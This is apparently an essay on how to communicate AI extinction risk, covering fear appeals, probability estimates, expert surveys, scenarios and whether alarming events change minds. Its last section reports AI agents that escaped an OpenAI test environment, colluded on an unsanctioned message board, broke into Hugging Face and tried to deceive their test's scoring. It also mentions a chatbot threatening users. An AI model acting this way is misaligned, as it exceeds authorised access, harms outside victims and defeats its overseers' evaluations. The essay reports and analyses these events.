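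In July 2026 Engagious tested a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

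The August script also had other changes. It included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that it makes people "dumber", which users didn't believe about themselves. Engagious also does not give the number of participants, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident with much confidence. The opposing script was weak, since participants didn't believe its promises of miracles in health and food production. A stronger one might have reduced support for the safety message, as the counterarguments did in the first AI Impacts poll.

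The order of the successful script combines the two strategies. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to Hugging Face and then catastrophe, and ended with specific policies. Conservatives accepted those policies more readily than "more regulation" in general. Nobody has yet run a large randomised trial comparing this order with a script that starts with extinction.

### Evidence on fear from health campaigns

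Research on other subjects covers many more people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly from studies of health. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

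Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people they could do something about the danger, with an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 without such a statement. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as having a test, than when they recommended a lasting change of habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average.

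That last result counts against the mortality avoidance argument, because many health messages warn of death and people don't generally reject them. It also suggests that adding a specific action, such as calling a senator before a vote, would improve an extinction warning. Fear works best for one-off actions like a single call.

AI differs from health in how much one person's action achieves. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, but a voter who calls a senator about AI lowers the danger only if thousands of others call too, the law passes, and it works. A campaigner can therefore truthfully tell the smoker that quitting will help, but can't promise the voter that calling will. Adding efficacy to an AI warning will probably help less than 0.43 suggests, unless the campaigner exaggerates what one call can do.

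### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to AI in this respect, because individuals can't protect themselves from it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share information on social media. They also measured effort by letting participants do a tedious number-checking task in return for real trees, which the researchers paid for.

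Different interventions came first on different measures:

- Making climate change seem closer raised belief by 2.3%, the largest gain on that measure.
- Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%.
- Gloomy messages meant to cause negative emotions raised sharing by 12.1%.
- No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including the gloomy messages.

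Frightening posts about the climate spread widely but didn't increase tree planting, so a message's reach may not show whether it changes behaviour. The trailer for *The AI Doc* could likewise have millions of views without changing what viewers do. Tree planting may have fallen because people who had just finished an exercise had less patience for another task, so the fall doesn't show that gloom made them give up.

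The general pattern of these effects probably transfers to AI, but their size probably doesn't. People in most countries have heard about climate change for decades, and many already believed in it, so messages had little room to increase belief. Fewer people have settled views on AI, so a message might move them further, as the newcomers at Harvard suggest, but an opposing message might then move them back just as easily. The climate interventions also worked mainly on people who weren't sceptics. Most importantly, people who run AI campaigns to prompt action have to measure whether anyone acts, and they need groups much larger than 45 people if they hope to detect changes of 2% or 3%.

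### Despair, anger and violence

Critics of alarming messages worry that people who believe humanity is doomed will stop trying to prevent catastrophe. There is little evidence for this. The health studies found no general backfire, and the climate study found only that gloomy messages reduced one kind of effort on one occasion. Neither followed people who hear such warnings every week for years, who seem most likely to despair. The Harvard study measured people's estimates of risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not whether they felt hopeless afterward. Researchers could easily add questions about mood and about what people think they can do, and repeat them a month later.

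A more serious possibility is that extinction warnings lead to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. This incident doesn't establish that extinction warnings cause threats, because people may make threats for other reasons, and almost everyone who hears the warnings makes none.

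The worry has some logic, though, because someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence by condemning it in advance and giving frightened people something lawful and useful to do. The health studies suggest that giving people something useful to do would also make the message more effective. Talking about near-term harms instead would not remove the risk. The British trial suggests that anger moves people to sign petitions about data centres, and some of them may direct that anger at the people who build the data centres.

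## Presenting uncertain and gradual risks: probabilities, charts and scenarios

Campaigners who have chosen a theme still have to show people a danger that nobody can observe as a whole. They can state its probability in numbers or words, plot a trend, or describe how the danger might unfold. In September 2026, a numerical estimate caused a public panic. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was, in his view, above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

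AI researchers call such a figure *p(doom)*, short for the probability of doom. Some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess".

### What a single figure leaves out

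A probability means little unless the speaker specifies the event, the time span and the conditions. Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as estimating a 50% chance of extinction, with no time span. He also cites a reported 70% estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which covers only the next three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

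Suppose Anna and Ben both say 10%.

- Anna means extinction within ten years if nobody slows AI down. She thinks a slowdown is as likely as not and would cut the risk to 2%. Her overall chance of extinction within ten years is therefore 6% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%).
- Ben means that AI will either kill everyone or permanently take control from people by 2100, and he has already allowed for a possible slowdown. He thinks extinction makes up a quarter of that risk, and that a fifth of the extinction risk falls within the next ten years. His chance of extinction within ten years is 0.5% (10% × 0.25 × 0.2).

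Anna thinks extinction in the next decade is 12 times as likely as Ben does, but listing their p(doom) figures in a newspaper would make them seem to agree.

Speakers can avoid this by giving several figures. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Its only figure for Christiano is the 46%, although it warns that definitions of doom vary.

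A probability alone also doesn't show how confident the speaker is in it. Axios observes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A 10% estimate that reflects ignorance justifies as much caution today as one based on crash records. But new evidence could quickly change the first estimate to 1% or 50%, so research is more valuable in that case.

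### Surveys of experts

With a survey, researchers can at least put the same question, in the same words, to many experts. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Kestin and Soares adapted one of the survey's questions for the Harvard audience.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates, made by a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. For its earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together people who worried about AI and people who didn't. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk. The table compares the questions and answers, which are medians except in the last row.

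| Survey | Event | Time span and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same, because people cannot control AI | None stated | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, after slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
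| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | The same | By 2100, after rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptical group | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| MIT | A catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | By 2030, on current trends | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

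MIT's experts gave much higher probabilities than the institute's panel, but the two groups were asked about different events. One very expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe in the MIT study. The panel's question required more than 800 million deaths, and the panel put the chance of that by 2030 at 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. When the institute asked about an AI disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert put the chance at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

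The worried group gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability more than 160 times as high as the sceptical group did. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon the harm will come and how complete it will be.

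The panel's estimate for 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. This scenario already looks doubtful, because OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from its AI in October 2026, four months after the panel answered.

Experts' answers can be as inconsistent as the public's. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction, the median answer was twice as high if the question specified loss of control, even though that is only one way it could happen. Different researchers answered the two versions, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

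The answer format can matter even more. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. When researchers gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee called the size of the difference surprising, but said the format had probably affected the experts in its forecasting tournament less. Many people may have no number in mind until they are asked, and then base their answer on the scale they are given.

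A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute once confused a share of votes with a probability. It asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and first published the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. This was like saying that a party that expects 23% of the vote has a 23% chance of winning. The institute corrected the mistake after readers objected.

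### Asking about worries instead

Some researchers object to questions like these altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried an open question. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. About 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. *Nature* used this figure in April 2026 in an article headed *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?*

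The 3% measures how many researchers had extinction foremost in mind, not how likely they thought it was. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers. The coders also counted existential risk (3.4%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), which together make up at most 10.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that most researchers had other priorities, but the 3% doesn't show that the rest considered extinction unlikely. Only 7.6% of the people they invited responded, all before the incidents of 2026.

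Neither type of question measures how much risk people will accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

People can also ask a chatbot for the odds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, asked the general question from the 2023 survey, gave answers that came to about 10%. The models' agreement with experts' estimates adds little evidence, because they learned from text that people wrote, probably including those estimates. Users might still take the answers as a neutral second opinion.

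### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, assigns a numerical range to each term it uses for probability.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
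| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

It also has a separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, for the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how the public reads these terms. People in 24 countries read sentences from an IPCC report, in 17 languages, and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words.

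Adding the range is easy, but the likelihood scale is poorly suited to AI catastrophe. The IPCC's definition of "very unlikely" covers both a 5% chance of human extinction, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, and a chance below 0.01%, Yann LeCun's estimate. Most people would find "very unlikely" reassuring, although few would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The confidence scale is more useful for AI, because "about 5%, with low confidence" separates the size of the estimate from the quality of the evidence.

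### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts may worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw such a statement considered the figures less certain, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as that the true number might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

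Those figures were official measurements of the present. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the problem with AI because it tested predictions, in this case of sea-level rise, on a representative sample of Americans. People trusted scientists more when a prediction came with both a best and a worst case than when it came alone. The gain disappeared when people were also told that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

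An honest forecast about AI usually needs an admission of that second sort, so giving a range probably won't earn forecasters extra trust. They should still give one, because this evidence suggests it loses them little trust, and they would probably lose more if they sounded certain and turned out to be wrong.

### The lake that stopped freezing

Charts can counter shifting baselines, but what they plot affects how sudden a trend appears. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Some participants saw a town's winter temperatures over several decades, while others saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. Both datasets reflected the same warming trend.

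People who saw the freezing record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw temperatures did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person in the first group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the second group. Follow-up experiments and computer modelling suggested that the freezing record created an illusion of a sudden shift.

A simple calculation shows where this impression comes from. Suppose winters warm steadily by 3 °C over 80 years, and the average winter crosses the lake's freezing threshold halfway through. Suppose also that individual winters vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. The chance that the lake freezes would change as follows:

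| Year | Average winter, relative to the threshold | Chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 °C | 98% |
| 20 | −0.75 °C | 84% |
| 40 | 0 °C | 50% |
| 60 | +0.75 °C | 16% |
| 80 | +1.5 °C | 2% |

The temperature rises by the same amount in every 20-year period, but most of the ice loss happens in the middle 40 years. Residents would remember the lake going from freezing nearly always to hardly ever.

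The freezing record therefore shows what happened to the lake but can mislead people about the climate. Skating did end, and a temperature curve that rises by 3 °C may not convey that loss. But someone who sees a sudden break in the record may look for a sudden cause, or expect warming to slow once the ice has gone. The choice of lake also matters, because a colder lake might have frozen every winter throughout the same warming, and its record would show no change. The safest solution is to put the two charts side by side and explain why one looks more abrupt.

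The shape of a chart of AI progress depends partly on how ability is scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden gains came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must get all ten independent steps of a task right. As its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. The steeper curve is accurate too, and it matters to an employer who needs the AI to finish the job. But the success rate per step is more useful for forecasting the next model, because it shows progress earlier.

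### What a dated story adds

A scenario can show how one development might lead to another, which a chart can't. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own research. By late 2027 its AI is deceiving it, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues at full speed, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, and a small group of people keeps control.

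Readers can identify the step they doubt, which they can't do with a 10% estimate alone. The two endings also show a decision that might make a difference. Dates make the story testable and seem to have helped it spread. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. People who judge the more detailed story to be likelier commit the *conjunction fallacy*, as the forecasters did with Poland. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in 1983, when they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimate, about 3.1% against 2.2%, although a California earthquake is only one of many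 possible causes of such a flood.

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, applies similar reasoning to Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. Predicting dangerous AI abilities by 2030 doesn't show that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail, or that everyone will be killed by then. If each of the five steps in a story has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has about a 17% chance (0.7^5).

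Critics can misuse this arithmetic. Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities may mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, safeguards are more likely to fail if AI has already learned to deceive its developers. An outcome may also be fairly likely even when each route to it is unlikely. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to a takeover, each with a 1% chance, would add up to a 20% chance.

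The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused the most trouble. When the story came out, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI was already 2028, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030. In January 2026, his 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The group then moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress.

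These forecasts concern different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Even so, anyone who took the later dates given in 2025 as proof that the story was wrong would have had to reconsider a year later. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but a year in a title makes an ordinary revision look like a failed prediction. A date works better as a target. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, and people can debate that goal without deciding whether 2040 is a good prediction.

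### A clock that doesn't measure time

The Doomsday Clock presents risk as time left until midnight, without giving a probability or a date. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced it in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, a setting that the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose because it looked good. The *Bulletin*'s experts now set it each year after considering nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI. In January 2026 they put it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

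Nobody can convert the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds to midnight into a probability, or work out how much of the setting is due to AI. The clock also didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which began and ended before the *Bulletin* reconsidered the setting. It works as a symbol because people understand at once that the experts think things are getting worse. But it suggests that disaster happens at a definite moment, which is misleading for climate change and for gradual harm from AI. The clock is also now so close to midnight that any further move towards it must be small. A move from 89 seconds to 85 sounds trivial beside the *Bulletin*'s 1991 move from ten minutes to 17, at the end of the Cold War.

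### Matching the tool to the decision

The best tool depends on what people need to decide. A minister considering a law to prevent an AI takeover needs two estimates of the probability of a defined event by a defined date, one if the law passes and one if it doesn't, because a single p(doom) can't show what the law would achieve. Emergency planners get more from several contrasting scenarios, because they have to work out who would do what and in which order. For a general audience, a sentence that gives the probability in both words and numbers is probably the safest choice. A symbol like the clock can at most prompt people to ask for that information.

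Probabilities work worst for gradual harm, because a forecaster needs an event to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's question counts only catastrophes in which more than 10% of people die within five years. If AI caused the deaths of 8% of people in every five-year period for 40 years, the deaths would never meet that threshold, although they would far outnumber those from a single loss of 10%. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to forecast, since people might never agree that it had happened. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A chart of that share would let people follow the trend without first agreeing on the point at which it becomes a catastrophe.

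## Whether alarming events change minds

Many people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will provide the single event that a diffuse risk lacks. They expect an AI system to do visible damage, the public to understand what a stronger system could do, and governments to act in time. This means hoping that people get hurt, and it assumes that alarming events reliably change minds. Research on other hazards and the one large AI incident so far, in July 2026, offer some evidence on whether they do.

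### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would ever make it obvious to everyone that AI with general, human-level abilities was close. He started from an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room through a wall vent while students filled in questionnaires. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke to the experimenter. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

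Latané and Darley also put real students together in groups of three. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as the students who were alone, about 98% of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25³). The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, sees only calm faces, and decides there is probably no emergency.

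Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm and so nobody will look foolish. He expects AI to produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, for these reasons:

1. Even leading experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one.
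2. The date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most. Everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them.
3. Achievements seem less significant once a machine has managed them. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.
4. Sceptics can therefore dispute any sign, and nobody can count on others to accept it.

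The first reason relies on two famous mistakes, and Yudkowsky grants that other people said "fifty years" and were right. The third reason has held up better. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has reached many of the milestones people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was near, including winning at Go and creating art, but none led to wide agreement that it was.

Fear of looking foolish explains less of the inaction on AI now than it did in 2017. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, so anyone looking to others for cues could see that many were alarmed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. That suggests governments could create an alarm for AI by agreeing in advance which test result would trigger which restriction, so that nobody would need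 persuading when the result came in.

### What an event needs to do

A fire alarm would show people that powerful AI is near, whereas a warning shot shows them that it is dangerous. Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI have proposed conditions an event must meet to lead to effective restrictions. The table lists the main conditions and one way an event could fail each.

| Condition | How an event could fail it |
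|---|---|
| It comes early enough | A severe pandemic keeps governments too busy to regulate AI while companies go on developing it |
| People feel its effects | A cyberattack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it |
| It is sudden | Armed robots spread one step at a time, and people get used to each step |
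| It is surprising | People already expect criminals to use AI for hacking |
| People blame AI | Nobody can establish whether AI helped to design a virus |
| People want less AI afterwards | Companies respond to an AI cyberattack by buying more AI for defence |
| A remedy is ready | Politicians want to act but have no workable proposal in front of them |

Even an enormous disaster can fail to change minds. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Recognising a danger can also make people want more of the technology. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and several tried to be the first to build one. But the Three Mile Island accident met most of the conditions for changing minds without killing anyone immediately.

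The writer Gwern makes a more basic objection, that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event rather than something they observe. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. People still disagree this way about the near misses of the Cold War. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It could not carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a fault to fix.

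Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event warns only people who already have a way to interpret it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients in different hospitals. Early reports blame a power cut in one place and a software update in another, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. ChatGPT was a warning to Elmore because she already had firm ideas about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. She left her job and started campaigning within months. She concludes that campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand, whether or not a disaster comes.

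### Extreme weather and what people blame for it

Extreme weather offers a test of Elmore's claim because it strikes people whatever they believe about the climate. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and estimated what share of each country's population had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over recent decades. Respondents rated their support for five climate policies and said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they thought climate change had worsened the effects of such weather in their country.

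For five of the seven kinds of weather, including heatwaves, droughts and river floods, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policies. Support was higher where more people were exposed to wildfires and lower where more were exposed to heavy rain, but neither link remained significant once the researchers controlled for land area and each country's beliefs about climate change. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather, however, were more supportive of the policies.

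This fits Elmore's view but is weak evidence that interpretation causes support. Cologna and colleagues note that people who already favour climate policies may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm. The researchers also knew only which country each respondent lived in, and someone in a flood-prone country may never have seen a flood.

*Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure more precisely, using official records for each American county. Its 1,451 participants repeatedly chose between two options that differed in their bonus and in the resulting carbon emissions. The emissions were real, because the researchers traded emission certificates according to people's choices. Each figure was visible only while the mouse cursor was over it, so the researchers could time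 how long people looked at the bonus and at the emissions.

Participants whose county had experienced extreme weather in the previous 30 days gave the carbon figures no more attention than others did. Political party mattered much more, with Democrats' odds of choosing the lower emissions about twice those of Republicans. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather looked at the carbon figures for longer and chose lower emissions more often.

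Wyss and colleagues found that recent extreme weather was associated with more attention to carbon among people who blamed climate change least, and with less attention among those who blamed it most. This is the opposite of what we would expect if events influenced only people who already had the right interpretation. Cologna and colleagues found a similar pattern in how policy support varied with exposure to floods, droughts and wildfires, but not with exposure to heatwaves or tropical cyclones. One possible reason is that people who are already convinced have little room to change. An event may therefore sometimes influence people who haven't been taught how to interpret it, even if its average effect is too small to detect.

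### When warnings keep coming

People may also respond less to each new warning, even when they understand it perfectly. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) uses location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone app that warns Ukrainians of attacks. People sought shelter quickly at first, but the response weakened as the war went on.

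Van Dijcke and colleagues found that Ukrainians moved less in response to alerts over time, and that neither better ways to shelter nor learning which alerts to ignore explained the decline. The response was weakest among people who had been living under an extended state of emergency, which suggests *alert fatigue*. The researchers estimate that the public's response to the alerts prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties, and that people could have avoided another 8–15% of the casualties in later periods if they had kept responding as they did at first. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) says that governments therefore need to sustain and adapt their messages in a long conflict. Van Dijcke and colleagues also found some evidence that messages emphasising the risk can revive the response.

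In a study of evacuation alerts summarised by the Living Library, the first text message also had a much larger effect than later ones. Phone connectivity fell by 80% within 90 minutes of the first alert. The smaller effect of later messages is weaker evidence of fatigue, because people who have already left can't leave again.

Air-raid alerts have advantages that AI warnings lack. Nobody in Ukraine doubted that the missiles were real, and the alerts called for one simple action that protected whoever took it. If people tire even of these alerts, they will probably tire of AI warnings that give them nothing to do. But fatigue affects what people do more than what they believe, and a Ukrainian who ignores an alert still believes the missiles are real. AI incidents could also keep people's attention if each was clearly worse than the last, whereas air-raid alerts are much alike.

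### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. These were the main events of the next four months:

- On 16 July Hugging Face reported an intrusion, according to Ingram, in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* OpenAI took at least a week from the first problems to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.
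- On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development.
- On 26 August OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports on the attack (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises them).
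- In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.
- On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI", which Jones (2026), in *Rogue AI!*, recorded in cartoons.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

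An incident inside a company can't warn anyone else if the company keeps it secret. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, there might have been no outside victim to report the attack, and the public might never have heard about it.

As Gwern's objection would lead us to expect, people disagreed from the start about what the event meant. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* contrasts two headlines. OpenAI announced that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address security incident", while the BBC wrote that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". On 23 July, Willison (2026) shared a commentary whose title asked whether this was the first known runaway AI agent "or a very bad marketing stunt".

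### Surprise and overreaction

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote one of the independent reports with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, then wrote that she had badly misjudged the attack beforehand. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

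Cotra had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could deceive the scoring system. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. She fears the attack could be the last clear warning, because later agents might hide their activity better. Platformer reports that her post and another account of the attack renewed debate over whether lawmakers should do more to slow AI development.

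In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) thinks commentators panicked. In his account, OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. He objects to talk of an "emergent AI society" and to a congressman's claim that the agents had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze" tactics. He thinks such language repeats the industry's advertising by making the product sound immensely powerful. He notes that an OpenAI employee at a hacking conference called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security".

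Higgins is right that METR's report leaves important questions open. It did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so it can't show how much skill the agents needed to get past them. But he also says the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, whereas METR describes the message board they used as unsanctioned. His suspicion about marketing also fits poorly with the fact that the victim went public first.

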